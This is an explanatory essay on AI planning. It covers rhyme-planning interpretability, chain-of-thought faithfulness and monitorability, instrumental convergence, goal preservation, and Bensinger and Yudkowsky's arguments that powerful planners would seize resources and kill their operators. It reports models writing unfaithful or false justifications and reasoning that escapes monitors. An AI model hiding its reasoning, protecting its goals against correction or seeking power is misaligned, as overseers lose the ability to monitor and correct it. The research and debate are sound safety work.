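Their account also explains why the network prefers short routes. Its training reward took off 0.1 points per step, but the network doesn't choose by comparing the lengths of routes. It usually picks a short path because the path's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. Someone who had only watched it play would probably have concluded that it was minimising steps.

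### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model from 2024, sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Because a language model produces text one piece at a time, it could instead look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They asked the model to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

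To see how, the researchers built a second network that imitates much of the first but has parts, called *features*, that often match recognisable ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" feature also helped cause the model to write "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, so in this report's terms writing "like" was a means to the rhyme.

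Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, after the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", inserting "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The same changes had no effect elsewhere in the text, so these features affected the ending only at the line break, where the model selected its target word.

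The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The couplet shows that such a plan can exist, but not how often the model relies on one.

Later work on other models has had mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for the coming rhyme in three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. A probe could read the rhyme at the line break in all three, and more clearly in larger models. But when they swapped activations between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. By contrast, *What's the Plan?* reports changing the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models by *steering*, which means shifting the activations in a chosen direction.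 The two results may be compatible, because a large shift can force a word on a model even if the model would not normally have settled on its rhyme at that point.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test, in which a model counts as planning only if the same internal representation helps to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases. They have a feature for "accountant" that makes them write "an" instead of "a" before it, and removing that feature changes what they write. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. This test fits the idea of a means better than a probe does, because it checks whether the earlier word depends on what the model is about to write.

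### What written reasoning reveals

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they act, but reading it isn't enough, because a model's account of its own thinking can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had done it. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Internally, it had estimated the sum and separately worked out the last digit.

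That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can also leave things out. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers. In 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures.

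*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes between whether a person can follow a model's reasoning, whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer, and whether it reflects how the model actually reached it. The woman could write clear and complete directions to the shop without mentioning the purpose of her trip, which was to see a friend who works there.

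A model also has less need to write a plan down if it can work it out internally. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (late 2026) reports that this ability is growing, and that several other properties that let people follow what AI systems are doing are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not how long the models took. Solving a mathematics problem is also different from planning actions, but a plan that a person could make in half an hour might now leave little trace in the text a model writes.

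*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that models reason better without writing if they were better at predicting text after their first stage of training. Some changes to a network's design also improve this ability. Later training by trial and error can give models more control over what their written reasoning contains, as can training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how much the written reasoning reveals, but expect it to reveal less as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction is linked to better reasoning without writing, and urges all leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

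Training can also make a model's written reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about its final output. This helped in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had compressed it. But reasoning can predict an action without giving its purpose. If a model writes "I will fetch the key" and then fetches it, the text predicts the action but doesn't show whether the purpose was to open the door. Testing that still requires removing the door and checking whether the model fetches the key anyway.

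## Predicting means when the end is unknown

As Arbital points out, anyone who could reliably predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would have to be as good at chess as the program. Yet a beginner watching it play an amateur could be almost certain that it would win. As a program gets stronger, a win becomes a safer prediction, but its moves become harder to predict, except where the best move is obvious.

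The win is easier to predict than the moves because an enormous number of different games end in a win. Suppose that at each of 40 moves the beginner narrows the program's options to two and guesses between them. She has about one chance in a trillion of guessing all 40. But if the program would still win after either move, her wrong guesses don't affect her prediction of the result. Similarly, the neighbour may not know whether the woman with no food will take a taxi or order a delivery, but he can be fairly sure that she will have eaten by midnight.

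To predict an outcome this way, an observer has to know the agent's end and that the agent is capable enough to reach it. If Deep Blue had faced an equally strong opponent, or if its programmers had set it to lose, the beginner would have had no reason for her confidence. An observer who doesn't know the end may still be able to predict what kind of plan the agent will follow.

### Many ends, one kind of plan

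Arbital gives the example of a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables carrying high-voltage current. She can't tell whether the builders wanted to make cars or computers. But many large projects need energy, and the best way to carry it probably doesn't depend much on the project. She can therefore conclude that somebody built the cables for a purpose, without knowing what it was.

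A class X of the plans open to an agent is *instrumentally convergent* if, for most ends, the best plan the agent could find falls in X. Plans in X can be very different from each other. One agent might want as many paperclips as possible, another as many diamonds, and a third to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. The best plans for all three would probably involve acquiring matter and energy, but the third agent would use them to build fortresses around its button.

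To claim that most ends lead to the same kind of plan, we need some way of counting ends. Arbital suggests writing utility functions as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long and keeping only those that an agent could calculate and plan with. A class of plans would then count as convergent if at least 90% of those functions led to a plan in that class. In practice nobody makes this count, so a claim of convergence rests on a judgment about how it would turn out.

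Such a claim doesn't imply that agents have a separate drive towards X. Arbital compares inferring such a drive to reasoning that people on planes must enjoy buying plane tickets, and so would buy any ticket offered to them. They bought their tickets because they expected them to get them where they wanted to go. An agent that picks the best plan for its end will choose a plan in X only when the best plan is in X. A chess program, for example, usually protects its pawns but will sacrifice one to reach checkmate.

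X is convergent only if plans outside X are not better for most ends, so it is also not enough to show that X would help with most ends. The $20,000 ticket to San Francisco would have helped the traveller, but a much cheaper one was on sale. Broad classes of plans pass this test more easily. It is hard to think of a plan that acquires no resources and still beats every plan that acquires some, but the narrower class "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" loses to any better way of mining.

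Arbital uses the same test to argue against the suggestion that AI systems with almost any end would trade with people and respect their property. An AI whose only end was paperclips could get more of them by trading than by doing nothing. But if it could get still more by taking everything within reach, its best plan would be to do that rather than respect people's property.

### Three towns or one

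Suppose a stranger is waiting at a station for one of two trains, which cost the same to take. One goes to a junction, where she can change for any of three towns, and the other goes straight to a fourth town. An observer doesn't know where she wants to go, so he treats the utility of each town to her as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution.

Each town is then equally likely to be her favourite, and the chance of a tie is zero. Three of the four towns lie beyond the junction, so she takes the junction train with probability 3/4. The observer can predict her train fairly well, although any guess about her destination has only a 1 in 4 chance of being right. With k towns beyond the junction, the probability would be k/(k + 1).

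This result depends on the details. The table assumes that each town's utility is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

| Situation | Chance that she takes the junction train |
|---|---|
| As described | 75% |
| The junction train costs her an extra 0.25 in utility | about 50% |
| A clerk at the junction picks one of the three towns at random | 50% |
| She values the three towns beyond the junction equally | 50% |

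The junction train reaches more towns, which makes her more likely to take it only if she can choose among the towns, she cares about the differences between them, and the train doesn't cost too much.

### Power as a means to most ends

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that AI systems with almost any goal would do better with more resources. In 2012, Nick Bostrom defined a convergent instrumental goal as one that would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. The goals Omohundro and Bostrom proposed include staying alive, keeping one's current final goals, acquiring resources and improving one's own thinking. Later writers treated most of these as ways of gaining power.

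Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea exact. The agent maximises expected utility, but an observer knows almost nothing about its utility function. He treats the function as a random draw from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other, rules out no range of utilities, and gives no chance to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney then considers rankings of the positions an agent could put itself in. When such an agent chooses between two positions that a ranking places one above the other, the ranking is:

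- *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower
- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher position
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher position with probability 1

This has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

For Tarsney, having power means being able to bring about a wide range of *lotteries*, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. The table shows four ways one position can offer a wider range than another.

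| The more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift each one slightly in any direction | Absolute |
| The same as in the first row, but only after some outcomes swap places | Weak |
| The same as in the second row, but only after some outcomes swap places | Strict |

The train to the junction is more powerful in the third sense because it would reach the fourth town if that town swapped places with one of the other three. The stranger is more likely to take it, but this sort of power does not always make a position more attractive. In Tarsney's counterexample, one option gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries that both keep C at 1/6 and make B more likely than A. An agent that prefers A to B takes the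 first option and one that prefers B to A takes the second, so the extra choice doesn't make the second option more popular.

Some of the older proposals follow from the first two rows. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if it had survived, it could usually have got much the same lottery by doing nothing. An agent that receives free information can always act as it would have without it. Money and energy come close to the second row if they help with every end. An agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position more powerful in this second sense.

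But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can be even weakly convergent. To see why, suppose a hat holds one slip for each of four towns, and someone will draw a slip to decide where to send the stranger. The stranger can either remove one slip or add two more for a town of her choice.

| Her utilities for the four towns | If she removes a slip | If she adds two slips |
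|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0 and 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

She wants the power to avoid the one bad town if she is easy to please, or to make the one good town more likely if she is hard to please. An observer who doesn't know which she is can't tell what she will do, and calling one option "more powerful" wouldn't help him.

Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is convergent has some truth but may not predict much. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up or risk too much to seek it. The claim may be little help in predicting what agents will do in a world where nobody can get close to such power, and where seeking it is risky and means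 giving up a quiet life.

One person's power in this sense also need not limit anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person's power does limit another's.

### What random desires favour

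Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*, and starts by separating two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that something is useful to have, and that it is worth pursuing. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. The extra cost of the junction train had the same effect.

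In Gallow's model, the agent's desires concern complete ways the world could turn out, including its own actions. An agent could therefore want to avoid interrupting its work to look for resources. How much it wants each possible world is random, independent of how much it wants any other, and on average the same for all of them. So for any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow still finds three biases.

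An agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an unpredictable action is an average over many outcomes, so it is seldom extreme. The expected utility of a predictable action depends on only a few outcomes, so the action is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one example with three actions, the most predictable has a 38% chance of being chosen and the least predictable 29%. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources leaves less to chance in general, and improving one's own intelligence may leave more to chance.

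The agent is also more likely to choose actions that lead to more choices later. Suppose there are five prizes, and it can either take today's, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. There is a four in five chance that its favourite is one of the later prizes, so it will probably wait. But Gallow points out that keeping choices open is different from staying alive. In another game, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to choose it. This result depends on the safe option leading to no further choices, whereas people who decline a round of Russian roulette usually have many left.

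Finally, in many decisions the agent is likely to keep its present desires. Suppose it will soon choose between A and B, and new desires would make it choose A. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose whichever it now prefers. It may also care whether its desires change, so there are three outcomes to compare: A with new desires, A with its present desires, and B with its present desires. If their values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, as in the example of the towns, keeping its present desires is best two times in three.

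Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of creating a superintelligent AI. A bias towards an action doesn't make it likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

A reader commenting on a draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* expected most agents with random desires to gain technology and resources early and use the extra control later. Gallow replied that there may be more plans of this kind, but that they may also leave more to chance, and it was hard to say which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that comparing single plans is the wrong test. Suppose an agent has 1,000 complete plans, 900 of which begin with improving its technology. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that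 the best one begins this way, though comparing any two plans would not show this. This fits Arbital's definition, which is about a class of plans rather than a single plan.

The reader also described a case with neither bias. Nothing is left to chance, and better technology makes each of the agent's actions change the world ten times as much without giving it any extra actions. If the value the agent places on each possible world is independent of the value it places on the others, it gains nothing, because larger changes lead to different worlds but not to more of them. If it values similar worlds similarly, as other readers thought more realistic, larger changes give it a better chance of reaching a world it values much more. Gallow's assumption of independence therefore removes one of the main reasons for wanting resources, even though it looks neutral.

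Another reader called the idea of "most goals" arbitrary, arguing that the goals that matter are the ones training gives to AI systems. That makes the question partly experimental. AI Beat (2026) describes a paper by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko that tries to measure instrumental convergence in current models with seven operational tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget is short.

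### Whether an agent has to keep its end

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its ends. People usually argue that it does because an agent that gives up an end becomes worse at achieving it. This is normally true, but instrumental rationality only requires agents to take the means to ends they have, so an agent that has abandoned an end no longer has to take the means to it. Abandoning an end therefore need not involve a time when the agent has the end and fails to take the means.

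Suppose the woman with no food is offered a pill that would replace her wish to eat with a wish to paint the fridge. If she takes it and spends the evening painting, she is at no point both intending to eat and refusing the means, so she is as coherent as the coward who decided that she didn't want the Holy Grail.

One reply is that she still wants to eat when she decides about the pill. By her own utilities, the taxi scores 888 and an evening without dinner scores 0, so if she maximises expected utility, she refuses the pill. Defenders of the timing argument answer that they deny only that abandoning an end is irrational, and aren't predicting what an agent will do. This answer is consistent, but the main worry about AI systems is what they will do. An AI that judges every action by its present ends, including actions that would change them, will usually protect those ends whether or not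 abandoning them would be irrational, but an AI that considers only the next step has no such reason to protect its ends.

One can also challenge the argument on its own terms. If the woman needs to keep wanting dinner to get it, then by taking the pill she fails to take a necessary means to an end she still has. This reply works better for the pill, which she swallows before her wish disappears, than for an ordinary change of mind, where there may be no earlier action to criticise.

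### Plans that would be dangerous whoever chose them

Instead of asking what plans for different ends have in common, one can fix an end and ask what its successful plans have in common. Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, giving plans different weights according to their length. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone:

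1. The task is so hard that a successful plan usually involves gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes threats.
3. People's bodies, and the food, water and air they need, are resources. People are also potential threats, because they could build a rival AI.

This argument doesn't require anyone to want people dead. In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo about a similar idea, Yudkowsky suggested imagining a faulty time machine, with no mind, that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. It would output actions that kill its operators if those actions led to the most paperclips, and whether they did would depend on the world, not on the machine's character.

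Ngo asked whether an AI would be safer if it only wrote plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that if the plan was a design for molecular machines, it made no obvious difference whether the AI sent the design straight to a laboratory or a person retyped it first. He accepted that a planner that considered only hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer, but someone could make it dangerous by giving it the real situation as the hypothetical one. Yudkowsky thought the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find. He considered a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" perfectly safe because it leaves the hard work to Ngo.

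An AI wouldn't necessarily choose a dangerous plan even if most successful plans are dangerous. Suppose that 40 of the 50 six-step sequences that end with the woman eating involve theft. A sequence drawn at random from those 50 would involve theft four times in five, but the neighbour can't conclude that the woman will probably steal, because she doesn't choose her plans at random and may reject every plan that involves stealing. Similarly, most possible computer programs may crash, but we can't infer much from that about the programs people use.

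How much this matters depends on how rare safe plans are. If 1 successful plan in 100 is safe, and an AI is 1,000 times as likely to produce any given safe plan as any given dangerous one, it will produce a safe plan about 91% of the time. If only 1 successful plan in a million is safe, the same AI will produce a safe plan only about 0.1% of the time. The argument therefore holds even if plans aren't drawn at random, as long as safe ones are rare enough. Bensinger gives reasons to think they are rare, but doesn't estimate how rare they are or how strongly training might favour them. If they are very rare, an AI banned from using one dangerous plan would probably just produce another.

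Bensinger expects AI systems to produce plans that are more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of people as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, though he concedes in a footnote that neither comparison describes machine learning well. He argues that people tend to trust ambitious plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human minds, which have much in common. He doesn't think training an AI on human writing would be enough to make it think like a person, just as a program can predict clouds without being a cloud.

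Readers disagreed about what training selects for. Several said that the usual training method favours simple networks, and one of them thought the result was quite similar to drawing networks at random until one performed well. Another objected that favouring simple networks differs from favouring short plans, because a network first learns a model of the world and then uses it to make plans. A third doubted that simplicity would help much, since human babies also learn from signals built into their brains and grow up with goals only loosely related to those signals. These comments show that training doesn't sample plans evenly, but they don't show whether it favours safe ones.

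In the dialogue, Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI designing molecular machines spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, that would be enough to kill them. Ngo also argued that AI systems could become better than people at science without developing long-term goals, because training on scientific questions would give them little reason to. Yudkowsky thought this possible in principle but unlikely to happen by default. He compared it to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, when both need almost the same skills.

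They came closest to agreeing about narrow tasks. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without pursuing goals in the world. He also said that if designing molecular machines took no new kind of thinking beyond predicting protein shapes, which the program AlphaFold 2 could already do, a later version of that program might do it just as safely. But he thought the design work would require different abilities. If he is wrong, systems that know nothing about people, and so can't plan to get rid of them, could produce some very ambitious plans, though these could still harm people by accident.
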